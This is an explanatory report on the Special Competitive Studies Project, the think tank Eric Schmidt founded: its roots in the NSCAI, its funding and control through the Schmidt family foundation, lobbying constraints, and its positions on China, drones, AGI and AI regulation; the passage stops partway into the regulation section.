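# Eric Schmidt and the Special Competitive Studies Project: funding, control and policy positions

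## What is SCSP, and why did Eric Schmidt found it?

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that advises the US government on competing with China in artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021. SCSP is a non-profit that describes itself as non-partisan. Its parent is a family foundation, the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation (the Schmidt Fund). SCSP publishes reports and runs summits, including a large annual technology fair in Washington. Since March 2026 it has also convened two commissions co-chaired by sitting US senators.

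Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and held senior posts there and at its parent company, Alphabet, until 2020. He led the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outsiders that advises the Pentagon on technology, from 2016 to 2020, according to *Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), the biography that accompanied his testimony to Congress in April 2025. From 2018 to 2021 he also led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), and SCSP grew directly out of that commission.

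### The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

Congress set up the NSCAI in 2018 as a temporary body to advise on how the United States should develop AI and machine learning to meet its security and defence needs. Schmidt chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice chair. The other thirteen commissioners included former officials, heads of research institutes and several people from the industry. Four of the fifteen commissioners came from large sellers of cloud computing: Andy Jassy of Amazon Web Services, Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google.

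In its 756-page final report, published in March 2021, the commission argued that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era, and that China could take the lead within a few years. It recommended doubling federal spending on AI research outside defence every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. It also proposed an academy to train technologists for government service, a green card for everyone who earned an AI doctorate at an accredited American university, and faster procurement at the Pentagon.

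By then, Congress had already acted on some of the commission's earlier work. In September 2021, days before the NSCAI closed, ExecutiveGov (2021), a news site on federal management, reported that the commission had produced five reports and that more than 19 of its recommendations had gone into the defence policy act for fiscal year 2021. Congress was still considering others for the next year's act and for separate science bills. Work told the site he hoped that departments, industry and universities would "continue this important conversation".

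### The launch and the transfer of staff

The NSCAI dissolved on 1 October 2021, and on 5 October Schmidt announced its successor. SCSP's press release, *Dr. Eric Schmidt announces Special Competitive Studies Project* (2021), promised recommendations to strengthen America's "long-term global competitiveness" as AI and other technologies reshaped security, the economy and society. It also promised a bipartisan board of national security figures, which SCSP now calls its board of advisors. Its members would include Work; Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defence for policy; Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser; and Mac Thornberry, a former chairman of the House Armed Services Committee. The release gave no deadline or budget. Miller reported in *Air & Space Forces Magazine* that the team behind the 756-page report would carry on and that Schmidt was committing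 his own money to the effort (*As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges to Continue*, 2021).

Schmidt gave his reasons in the same release. He said that federal grants had paid for part of his graduate work in computer science, and that his two government posts had been a way of giving something back. Those posts had convinced him that the country "needs to think, organize and compete in significantly new ways". He thought government could not be passive but needed help. He did not mention the bills still before Congress. It is reasonable to infer that they were part of his motive, given the timing and the decision to keep the commission's staff together, but he did not say so. SCSP does say on its home page that it builds on the NSCAI's work and intends to extend it to technologies beyond AI and concerns beyond national security.

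The continuity is plainest in the staff list. The biographies on SCSP's team page, which mention dates as late as 2025, give these moves among others:

| Name | Post at the NSCAI | Post at SCSP |
|---|---|---|
| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director | President and chief executive |
| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Executive vice president and chief operating officer |
| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations and designated federal officer | Senior vice president and chief of staff |
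| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy, communication and engagement | Vice president, communications |
| Joe Wang | Senior adviser | Vice president, global affairs |
| PJ Maykish | Leader of classified research | Vice president, strategy |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director |
| Rama Elluru | Director of research and analysis | Senior director for governance and intellectual property |
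| Jenilee Keefe Singer | Director of legislative affairs | Senior director of government affairs |

Several years after SCSP's launch, 14 of the 23 staff members listed below Bajraktari on the page had worked for the commission. The figure doesn't show what share of the commission's staff joined SCSP, and not everyone joined immediately. Maykish, for example, spent part of 2021 at the National Security Council. Some of the ties are older than the commission. Gable had been director of operations for the Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt chaired, and Bajraktari had served under Work at the Pentagon. Besides Schmidt and Work, four commissioners appear on the page's list of current and former expert advisers: Horvitz, Chris Darby, José-Marie Griffiths and Mignon Clyburn.

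After the move to SCSP, the people who had prepared the NSCAI's advice could go on advising the government without having to open their meetings or files. A designated federal officer, as Ponmakha had been, makes sure that a government advisory committee obeys the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires open meetings and public records. The NSCAI had resisted these requirements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued, and a federal court ruled in December 2019 that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission and in June 2020 that the Federal Advisory Committee Act did too. Neither law applies to a private charity that studies policy on its own account.

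### The Rockefeller precedent

Schmidt had in mind a model older than the commission, the Special Studies Project, which ran from 1956 to 1960. SCSP's name adds only the word "Competitive". Nelson Rockefeller conceived the earlier project as president of his family's foundation, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which paid for it. He recruited Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard academic he had met the year before, to direct it. Panels whose members included the physicist Edward Teller, the future secretary of state Dean Rusk and the magazine publisher Henry Luce wrote reports on foreign policy, defence, the economy, education and democracy. The collected reports appeared in 1961 as *Prospect for America*.

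The defence panel made the project famous. It rushed out its report in January 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and called for a large arms build-up to answer what the panel took to be Soviet military superiority. *The New York Times* put the report on its front page, and within weeks President Eisenhower had taken up many of its main recommendations in his State of the Union address. SCSP credits the Rockefeller project with shaping Eisenhower's policies and both parties' presidential campaigns in 1960, and sees "the same potential" in its own work. Eisenhower's address supports at least part of the claim about him, though Sputnik must have been much of the reason he took up the recommendations.

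The precedent is attractive because a rich family's foundation could pay for a study, bipartisan participants gave it standing, and the findings reached the president without any official body having asked for them. SCSP copied the arrangement closely, including the division into panels. It has already lasted longer than the earlier project, which ended after four years.

Kissinger was the link between the two. He and Schmidt published a book in 2021, *The Age of AI*, with the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher, according to *Eric Schmidt*, a biography from Schmidt Sciences, the research charity that Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. In the launch release, Kissinger compared 2021 with when he and Rockefeller began, and said he was very pleased that Schmidt had decided to lead the effort. SCSP later supported a series of papers at the Kissinger Center at Johns Hopkins University.

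### Reports, summits and partners

SCSP divided its work into six panels on foreign policy, intelligence, defence, economy, society and future technology platforms. It published its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022. That month it also held a Global Emerging Technology Summit, where the speakers included national security adviser Jake Sullivan, deputy secretary of defence Kathleen Hicks and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. This was unusual access for an organisation less than a year old. It is hard to tell how much came from Schmidt's name and how much from staff who had until recently been federal officials.

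SCSP has since done much of its work with partners. In 2023 it ran workshops on technology and national security at several universities, including Dakota State, whose president, Griffiths, had served on the NSCAI. With the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute with long ties to the Pentagon, it held war games that simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and tested whether commercial technology could help defend the island. SCSP and Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory wrote a framework for identifying the uses of AI with the most serious consequences. SCSP also gave the Australian Strategic Policy Institute a grant for a tracker of which countries lead in critical technologies, and later began a joint project with the institute on AI in intelligence analysis.

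From 2024 SCSP's work shifted towards large public events. The biggest is the AI+ Expo, a stand-alone technology fair in Washington's convention centre. The Washington Times (2024) reported that more than 11,000 people had registered for the first, in May 2024, with headline speakers from the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon alongside companies such as Palantir and Nvidia. Before the 2026 fair, Bajraktari (2026), in *The Countdown is On*, offered exhibitors an audience of over 20,000. SCSP's sales page for the next fair, *Exhibit in 2027*, lists more than 18,000 registrations, with over 600 speakers and 200 exhibitors. These are the organiser's own figures, and not everyone who registers attends, but the growth since 2024 is substantial.

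The 2026 programme gives a fair idea of whom SCSP can bring together. SCSP's *Schedule at a Glance* lists the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the acting secretary of labour and an under secretary of energy, as well as product demonstrations by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. Other think tanks, including the Atlantic Council and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, held their own sessions, and there were day-long programmes on Taiwan, India, Africa and the war in Ukraine. The Exchange, a conference for national security officials and companies, met alongside the main event for the sixth time.

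### SCSP in 2026

On 5 March 2026 SCSP announced the first of its own commissions, the Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy, which is to write a national strategy for quantum technology. Bajraktari co-chairs it with Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat. Quantum Computing Report's *SCSP Launches Bipartisan Commission on U.S. Quantum Primacy (CUSP)* lists executives from IBM, Google and IonQ among the commission's 14 members, along with Jack Hidary of SandboxAQ, whose board Schmidt chairs.

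Twelve days later SCSP (2026) launched the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing, which Bajraktari leads with Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat. Ten of its 14 other commissioners work for or advise companies and investment firms, including Nvidia, AMD, General Motors and Boston Dynamics; the other four come from universities and a university laboratory. The commission released ten preliminary findings in October 2026, and its final report is due in March 2027. It is a private body that SCSP created and runs, and SCSP chose its form. Its name closely follows the NSCAI's, so a casual reader could mistake it for a federal commission, and the two senators give it a standing that Congress as a whole has not.

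The rest of SCSP's output is broad, and much of it is now media. Recent reports cover AI in the Army officer corps, Chinese electric cars in South-East Asia, supply chains for nuclear fusion and, in a survey with the polling company Gallup, Americans' views of AI. Twice a week Bajraktari and Martijn Rasser, a vice president who once served in the CIA, present a live online programme, SCSP's *President’s Tech Brief*. The president in the title appears to be Bajraktari. The newsletter index in SCSP's *Sitemap* (2026) includes trip reports on India and Taiwan, an item on how to cook Taiwanese food, and essays by participants in SCSP's International Strategy Forum.

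SCSP's staff has grown along with its programme. It had about 30 full-time employees at the end of 2023, and a later, undated count puts the number at 52. Even at that size, it would be small compared with the fair it runs, which relies heavily on exhibitors and outside partners for its content.

Bajraktari was still president and chief executive in October 2026. There is a conflicting report about the chair. In June 2026, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (IT之家, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home, described Schmidt as SCSP's former chairman while reporting remarks he had made at an AI+ Expo. But the article gets either the number or the date of the expo wrong. It places the remarks at the second expo, in May 2026, while the convention authority's listings show that the second took place in June 2025 (Events DC's *SCSP AI+ Expo*) and the third in May 2026 (Events DC's *AI Expo for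 National Competitiveness*).

Schmidt is SCSP's chair, although the news article calls him its former chair. SCSP's own team page lists him as chair, as does *Eric Schmidt*, an Aspen Security Forum speaker profile that was online in July 2026. His Schmidt Sciences biography, online a month later, says he "currently Chairs" the project. None of these pages shows when it was written, so they may be out of date. But Schmidt Sciences, his own charity, is better placed to know his position than a news article that cites no announcement, and there is no sign of a successor. The word "former" probably comes from his old job at Google, which the article mentions in its headline.

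## Who pays for SCSP, and who controls it?

Eric and Wendy Schmidt pay for SCSP through the Schmidt Fund, and by 2024 they were the Fund's only directors. The Fund is a private foundation, a type of US charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family and faces stricter rules on lobbying and self-dealing than a public charity. The couple give it money, and it invests what it does not spend. It pays SCSP's staff and bills directly, so SCSP does not need to raise money from anyone else. Outsiders see little of SCSP's finances because the Fund reports them within its own much larger accounts.

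### From the Schmidts to the Fund

The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation reported $359.5 million in contributions for 2021 in its *Form 990-PF* (2022), the public tax return that private foundations must file every year. Foundations must list on the form any managers who have given more than 2% of everything the foundation has received, and the Fund listed Eric and Wendy Schmidt. It also reported that nobody had become a substantial contributor during the year.

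These answers don't rule out smaller donors, and there have been some. Cause IQ's *Program areas at The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation* lists a $65,000 grant from the New Venture Fund, another charity, in 2022. Granted AI, a website for people seeking grants, lists $2 million from the Mastercard Impact Fund in 2023. Neither site connects the money with SCSP, and the two gifts together make up less than 1% of the contributions the Fund received in those years.

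The Fund's totals since SCSP began, from ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*, a page of data from its tax returns, are as follows:

| Year | Contributions received | Total expenses | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $359.5 million | $78.3 million | $1.72 billion |
| 2022 | $23.3 million | $186.1 million | $1.12 billion |
| 2023 | $233.7 million | $374.7 million | $1.40 billion |
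| 2024 | $255.3 million | $313.0 million | $1.59 billion |

In 2022, SCSP's first full year, contributions to the Fund fell by 94%, but the Fund more than doubled its spending. Its assets are large enough to support SCSP through a year in which the Schmidts give little.

Gifts to the Fund are tax-deductible, so if the Schmidts claim the deduction, other taxpayers bear part of the cost, as they do with any American charity. Private foundations like the Fund must spend roughly 5% of their investments on charitable purposes each year. The Fund's required amount for 2021 was $61.2 million, and money spent on SCSP counted towards it, as a grant to a university would.

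### A company inside a foundation

In the small print of its launch release, SCSP called itself a private foundation and a "subsidiary of Schmidt Innovation Fund". In its privacy notice a few months later, SCSP (2022) gave its full name as Schmidt Special Competitive Studies Project, LLC, which makes it a limited liability company. The two descriptions are consistent if the Fund is the company's only owner, because US tax law normally treats a single-owner LLC as part of its owner. SCSP would then share the foundation's tax status and file no separate income tax return. Schmidt Sciences, the couple's research charity, is also an LLC and a subsidiary of the Fund, according to its *FAQs*.

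The Fund's 2021 return fits this reading. The Fund listed SCSP as a direct charitable activity, meaning work that a foundation carries out itself, rather than as a grant recipient. SCSP cost $2,046,073, making it the Fund's second largest such activity that year, after Rise, a $10.4 million programme for talented teenagers. The return also lists Bajraktari as an officer of the Fund, and three of the Fund's five best-paid employees below officer level were SCSP's Gable, Ponmakha and Rigler.

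If SCSP were a separate organization, it would have to publish a return showing its income, board and highest salaries. Instead, it has one line in the Fund's return, and even that may not appear every year, because foundations have to list only their four largest activities on the form. SCSP's home page did not name the Fund in October 2026.

Convergent Research, another of the Fund's projects, shows what would change if SCSP became independent. It sets up focused scientific projects and, like SCSP, was an LLC inside the Fund in 2021. Its chief executive was on the Fund's payroll. At the end of 2022, according to Cause IQ, the Fund gave Convergent Research $8.2 million in cash and the Fund's interest in the LLC. The next year, Convergent Research appeared among the Fund's outside grantees, with a grant of $15.8 million. There was no record of a similar separation for SCSP by 2024, when two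 of its executives were still on the Fund's payroll.

### What SCSP costs

The $2.05 million is for 2021, when SCSP was public for less than three months. Granted AI lists SCSP's expenses as $13.4 million without giving a year. The year is very probably 2022, because Granted AI's descriptions of the Fund's activities match those that Intellispect, a site that republishes charity data, took from the 2022 return, and the salary it lists for Bajraktari is his 2022 salary. However, Granted AI also uses some totals from 2023, so the year is not certain.

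If the figure is right, SCSP accounted for about 7% of the Fund's spending in 2022, up from under 3% in 2021. Growth on that scale is plausible because the Fund's spending on wages for staff below officer level rose from $1.3 million to $8.7 million, and its spending on travel and conferences rose from $184,000 to $8.6 million, though other projects must have contributed to both increases.

Even an exact figure might leave out some relevant spending. In 2022 the Fund gave the Alliance of Democracies Foundation $200,000 towards two conferences. One was called the Global Emerging Technology Summit, which was also the name of the event SCSP held that September. That money counts as a grant, so it may not be included in the line for SCSP. The 2021 return listed the International Strategy Forum, which SCSP now runs, as a separate activity costing $1.3 million.

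For 2023 and 2024, ProPublica gives the Fund's totals but no separate figure for SCSP. The full returns should include one if SCSP was still among the Fund's four largest activities. SCSP's budget can't be estimated from the totals because they include hundreds of grants and, by 2024, Schmidt Sciences. There is therefore no firm figure for SCSP's budget since it started the AI+ Expo.

In 2023, the Fund's five highest-paid employees, excluding officers, all worked for SCSP and earned between $298,650 and $463,500. Bajraktari earned $579,500 in 2022.

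The 2023 return lists him as chief executive only through May, with pay of $341,718. Five months at his 2022 salary would have come to about $241,000, so the 2023 figure may include a bonus or a final payment. The 2024 return lists him as chief executive again, but with no pay, while Gable received $418,971 and Ponmakha $371,658. He was still running SCSP in 2026. Neither return gives a reason for the change. The most likely explanation is that he moved to another employer's payroll in mid-2023 and kept running SCSP, but he may have worked unpaid.

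Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, an undated directory entry, gives SCSP a new parent, describing it as funded through the Fund "as a subsidiary of The Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation". An operating foundation would suit SCSP well, because it spends most of its money on its own programmes rather than on grants. But the entry cites no source, the Fund stated in its 2021 return that it was not claiming to be an operating foundation, and the 2024 payroll still ties SCSP to the Fund. The Schmidts may have reorganised their charities since then, but the entry is weak evidence of that, and it would take a filing or an announcement to confirm it.

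### Other income and the AI+ Expo

SCSP does not appear to have relied on government money, at least in its early years. In *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form for a House committee, Schmidt (2023) reported no federal grants or contracts for SCSP over the previous three years and no payments from foreign governments. The form covers only payments related to the subject of the hearing, so it does not rule out other government funding.

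The AI+ Expo is a more likely source of income, since a fair with hundreds of exhibitors could bring in a good deal. Stand fees would probably appear in the Fund's accounts as other income. In 2024, the year of the first fair, the Fund's other income from all sources was $831,522, or 0.2% of its revenue, so either the fair earned less than that or some of its income is not in that figure. Accountants can record sponsorship as a contribution, which would make it part of that year's $255.3 million in contributions, and an outside events company may have collected some of the fees. ProPublica's figures also stop at 2024, before the fair reached its present size.

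So the Fund quite possibly subsidises the fair, but the accounts do not show whether it does. Corporate money would matter even if it were much less than the Fund's, because some companies at the fair sell AI to the government, and SCSP advises the government on how to buy and use it.

### Directors and advisors

The Fund's directors have the final say over its money. In 2021 they were Eric Schmidt, who is also president; Wendy Schmidt; and Eric Braverman, who worked full time for $580,800. Braverman left the board in August 2023, and the 2024 return lists only the Schmidts. Neither takes a salary. In 2021 each reported working an average of one hour a week for the Fund, which doesn't include the time Eric Schmidt spends as chair of SCSP.

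The owner of an LLC can ordinarily decide who manages it and how much money it gets, though the operating agreement sets the exact terms. Schmidt told the House committee that he was a director of both SCSP and the Fund. The team page does not name any other directors.

The Schmidt Fund also buys legal, IT, investment and accounting services from Hillspire, the Schmidts' family office, which it paid $2.4 million in 2021 and $3.4 million in 2022. Tax law forbids most dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, with exceptions that include reasonable pay for necessary services. The Fund reported that all its dealings with insiders in 2021 fell within the exceptions.

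The four members of SCSP's board of advisors cannot, by virtue of that title, stop a report or remove the chair. At its launch, SCSP promised a bipartisan board that would join Schmidt "to lead the effort", which sounds like a governing board. The group is bipartisan, since Flournoy and Work served under President Obama, Schadlow served under President Trump, and Thornberry is a Republican. But SCSP's team page calls them advisors, and none of them appears in the Fund's 2021 return, which had to list every director and officer. SCSP's internal rules could give them some power, but SCSP has not described any. Because of their reputations, it would embarrass SCSP if Flournoy or Thornberry resigned in protest at a report, and Schmidt presumably takes that into account.

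SCSP also lists 43 expert advisors, "current and former", without separating the two. One of them, Vincent Stewart, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, died in 2023. Former officials are the largest group and include Condoleezza Rice, who was secretary of state, and Michael Morell, who was acting director of the CIA. The academics include the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry. Several advisors are technology investors, such as Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Another advisor, Jonathan Rosenberg, is a former Google executive who wrote a book about the company with Schmidt. SCSP gives only the advisors' names, so readers have to find out for themselves which ones invest in the industries it writes about. It does not say how often it consults them or on what.

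Bajraktari runs SCSP from day to day, with Gable, Ponmakha and a group of vice presidents. Schmidt's part in the work is harder to establish, because neither SCSP's launch release nor its team page explains who chooses the topics or approves the reports. Even if he reads none of the drafts, he and his wife control the money, and Bajraktari would hardly need to be told his chair's views on China or AI.

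EPIC, the civil liberties group that sued the NSCAI over its secrecy, has called SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission". This is a fair description of who holds power. Congressional committee leaders and two cabinet secretaries chose the commission's fifteen members, and Schmidt had one vote among them. At SCSP, nobody outside the Schmidt family has a documented power to overrule him. The comparison is limited because the commission's advice had an official standing that SCSP's lacks, though the government is free to ignore both.

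### What the lobbying rules allow

SCSP exists to change government policy and employs two senior directors of government affairs, but US tax law nearly bans private foundations from lobbying. Under section 4945 of the tax code, a foundation that spends money trying to influence legislation owes a tax of 20% of the amount, and a manager who knowingly agreed to the spending can also owe tax. Public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying, but SCSP is part of the Fund, so it comes under the stricter rule for private foundations. The Fund declared in its 2021 return that it had not tried to influence legislation, though SCSP had barely started work by then.

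The rule leaves SCSP a good deal of freedom, partly because it covers only legislation. If no new law is needed, SCSP can urge the Pentagon to change how it buys software, or the Commerce Department to tighten export controls (limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad), without lobbying under the rule.

A foundation may publish nonpartisan analysis, study or research, even on bills before Congress. A "nonpartisan" report may still favour a particular bill if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The foundation may not send the report only to people on one side of the question, or directly urge readers to act on the bill, for instance by writing to their senators. Much of what SCSP produces is long public reports that end in recommendations, and these can easily meet the conditions.

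A foundation may also give technical advice on a bill to a congressional committee or other government body that has asked for it in writing. The request must come from the whole body, not from a single member. Testimony at a committee's written invitation can therefore qualify as technical advice, even when the witness argues for a bill.

SCSP's commissions on quantum technology and robotics are a less obvious case, because a senator who co-chairs a private commission is not making a request on behalf of a Senate committee by doing so. If the commissions' reports recommend specific bills, SCSP will probably have to rely on the exception for nonpartisan analysis. It would need to be more careful in private conversations with the senators about drafting or passing a bill, since those are not published research.

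As a private citizen, Schmidt can still lobby Congress for any law he likes, subject to the ordinary disclosure rules, as long as the Fund does not pay for it.

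## Do SCSP's positions match Schmidt's own?

SCSP's positions mostly match Schmidt's. They agree on China, drones and America's need for more electricity. They conflict over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In January 2025 SCSP urged the government to start several AGI programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, and two months later Schmidt co-wrote a paper opposing that kind of programme. In 2023 they also differed over who should write the rules for AI.

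Many of the texts in which Schmidt and SCSP agree are not independent of each other, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Schmidt signed the opening pages of several SCSP reports as its chair and used that title in *Foreign Affairs* and before Congress. His paper on superintelligence, his newspaper essay on AGI and his television interviews are better evidence of his views apart from SCSP.

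### China

SCSP published its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness*, in September 2022. In the preface, Schmidt and Bajraktari called competition with China "the defining feature of world politics today" and said it centred on a group of emerging technologies. The report then describes a defeat in which China controls the world's digital infrastructure, takes in trillions of dollars from the next wave of technology and annexes Taiwan. SCSP expected the years from 2025 to 2030 to decide the outcome.

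Schmidt's essay "Innovation Power" appeared in *Foreign Affairs* about five months later, at the end of February 2023. He defined innovation power as the ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies, and argued that it would decide the contest between the two countries. The preface said that "free societies, open markets, democratic government" and the world order were at stake, and the essay lists the same things in the same order, in nearly the same words. Schmidt had signed both, so the match shows that he and SCSP's staff shared material, but not who wrote the sentence.

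SCSP did reuse the title phrase of Schmidt's essay that September, when it called its report on generative AI "The Future of Innovation Power" (*Special Competitive Studies Project Releases Generative AI Governance and Foreign Policy Memos*, 2023). Schmidt also warned about foreign-owned online platforms some months before SCSP did. His spring 2022 essay, *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security*, described them as a risk to American society, and SCSP's first report has a similar passage that names TikTok.

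In May 2024 SCSP described a greater threat in *Vision for Competitiveness*, which its staff modelled on NSC-68, the secret 1950 paper that set out America's Cold War strategy of containment and rearmament. The opponent was now an "Axis of Disruptors" made up of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and SCSP said the government should prepare for the arrival of AGI. Schmidt took a similar position in April 2025, when he told the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as SCSP's chair, that if China reached superintelligence first, the balance of power would change in ways nobody could predict.

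SCSP and Schmidt agree on export controls, and SCSP stated its position two months earlier. Its January 2025 advice on AGI called for strict controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article that accompanied Schmidt's March 2025 paper, was more specific. It proposed that the government treat AI chips rather like uranium, with records of where they go, built-in limits on what they can do and powers to shut down smuggling. Benzinga's *US Could Lose AI Race To China, Warns Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (25 September 2025) reported his view that existing controls had slowed China's pursuit of AGI, but that Chinese companies excelled at putting AI to practical use.

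He was also worried about Chinese open-weight models. He argued that because anyone can download and run them, the rest of the world may adopt them more readily than American ones. In May 2024, SCSP had already predicted that many countries would settle for cheaper open models because they could not build the best systems themselves. But at the time it saw open models mainly as a strength of American innovation, with some risk of misuse. Schmidt's later emphasis on Chinese models reflects what happened in between, above all the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

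In June 2026, IT Home reported that Schmidt had criticized China's open-source AI. These are his most recent known remarks on the subject, and he probably made them in May 2026. The site muddled the details of the expo where he spoke, so the date is uncertain, but news sites rarely wait a year to report a speech.

### Drones and the future of war

An offset strategy uses better technology to cancel out an opponent's advantages, such as larger forces. SCSP's defence panel proposed one, Offset-X, in *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense* (October 2022). The panel wanted American forces to fight in small, dispersed units linked by data networks, pair soldiers with machines, and update their software faster than China could.

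Much of the panel's evidence came from Ukraine, where troops were using cheap drones to find and destroy Russian armour and civilians were reporting enemy positions through a government app. The panel also drew on Schmidt's own observations. Its dozens of references include his report on a trip to Ukraine, which SCSP had published earlier in the year.

Two months later Schmidt and Robert Work, a member of SCSP's board of advisors, argued for the same strategy in the 19FortyFive article *Offset-X* (2022). They wrote that they wanted to restore unquestioned American military primacy. SCSP published a fuller version of the plan as *Offset-X* (2023) the following May.

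At first Schmidt went further than SCSP on autonomous weapons. In its 2022 report, SCSP described AI that helped people decide faster and sometimes made decisions itself under human supervision. A few months later, in "Innovation Power", Schmidt predicted that armed autonomous drones on the ground and in the air would eventually replace soldiers and manned artillery altogether. At an investment conference in Saudi Arabia in October 2024, he said the US Army should give away its stored tanks and buy drones.

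By September 2025 SCSP had reached much the same position. *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff et al., 2025) begins with a fictional American defeat in a 2027 war over Taiwan. In the opening letter, Schmidt and Bajraktari describe a move "from a war with machines to a war of machines" and argue that no commander could direct a million drones without AI. The report proposes a flexible innovation fund of at least 1% of the Pentagon's budget and a new command to develop weapons and tactics together. It also drops the old goal of primacy over every adversary, calling supremacy unrealistic at present.

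Drones became far more important in Ukraine between 2022 and 2025, and many defence analysts with no connection to Schmidt also changed their minds, so SCSP did not necessarily change its position to follow its chair. SCSP's work in 2026, including its robotics commission and its report on AI in the Army officer corps, continues in the same direction.

### AGI and superintelligence

SCSP wrote *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) as a memo to the incoming Trump administration. SCSP adviser PJ Maykish presented the memo's proposals on the organisation's podcast on 10 January, in *AGI with PJ Maykish* (2025). SCSP argued that America had better AI models for the moment, but that China was better organised, with at least two national programmes openly aimed at AGI, and generated about twice as much electricity. The United States had no named AGI programme.

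SCSP proposed a set of parallel "moonshot" programmes. One would build a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington area, with a general in charge and the president's AI adviser overseeing the work. A steering committee would have six months to get the country to "multiple Manhattan-styled programs", and a national infrastructure bank would help pay for the data centres and power. SCSP also wanted the National Security Council to give the president options to destroy, disrupt or delay AGI systems that other countries had turned into weapons against the United States. SCSP said the country could "secure dominance for the next century" if it did all this.

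Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Dan Hendrycks, director of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) reported on 6 March that the three men opposed a government-backed, Manhattan Project-style push for AGI.

Their argument starts with AI that can do AI research. The first country to have it might improve its systems so fast that nobody else could catch up, and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. That country could then use the superintelligence to dominate its rivals, or lose control of it and put everyone at risk. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, through covert interference, cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, missile strikes on data centres. Schmidt and his co-authors thought such attacks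 would be fairly easy. If every government expects them, none should risk an open bid for superintelligence.

They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear war. To make the threat credible, they wanted the United States to expand its ability to mount cyberattacks and to watch foreign AI programmes more closely. Alongside deterrence, they also wanted tighter control of chips and more chipmaking at home.

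The case against a Manhattan Project for AGI follows from MAIM, which is supposed to deter exactly that kind of bid. China would probably detect the project early and would have no reason to wait for America to win, so the project could provoke sabotage or a dangerous race without delivering the lead that justified it.

Deterrence of this kind may not be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI projects will become very hard to hack or sabotage. The only threat left would then be a missile attack, which is frightening to rely on in a crisis. A government could also attack too early or too late, because progress towards superintelligence, unlike a nuclear launch, may look like ordinary AI research from outside.

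Some of SCSP's advice fits the paper well, including the export controls and the plans for attacking foreign AI systems. One can also support government projects that apply AGI to national security while opposing a race to superintelligence. But SCSP's advice conflicts with the paper's on what the government should do. SCSP took the Manhattan Project as its model and lasting American dominance as its goal. Schmidt and his co-authors argued that the Manhattan Project was the wrong model because other powers wouldn't tolerate that dominance.

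*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes a 2024 report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an official advisory body, that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. SCSP's memo, published shortly after that report, took a position closer to the commission's than to the one Schmidt, SCSP's chair, would soon publish.

Schmidt moved further from the memo in August 2025, in a *New York Times* essay with the technology analyst Selina Xu. They wrote that nobody could be sure how soon AGI would arrive, and that Silicon Valley's fixation on it was alienating the public and diverting attention from useful things AI could already do. They warned that China cared less about surpassing human intelligence and might pull ahead by using the technology it had. SCSP had told the new administration that the next level of AGI was expected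 that year and had asked it to organise around that prospect.

The essay also seems inconsistent with Schmidt's own paper from five months before, which presented superintelligence as a potential national emergency. The two can be reconciled, since a government can guard against a danger without making it the centre of its industrial policy. Still, his emphasis had changed, and so had other people's. A commentary published at the time, *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, grouped the essay with two other articles as signs that a shared American view of AI and national power was breaking down.

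SCSP still has a version of its advice on its website, titled *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, and does not appear to have withdrawn it. Its main new projects of 2026, commissions on quantum technology and robots for manufacturing, are closer in spirit to the essay with Xu. Neither is about AGI, though, so they don't settle which view SCSP now holds.

### Regulation and energy

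In mid-May 2023, Schmidt told NBC's *Meet the Press* that he would rather have the AI companies define reasonable limits for themselves. He said that nobody in government could get the rules right, but that the industry could get them roughly right and the government could then build a regulatory structure around them.

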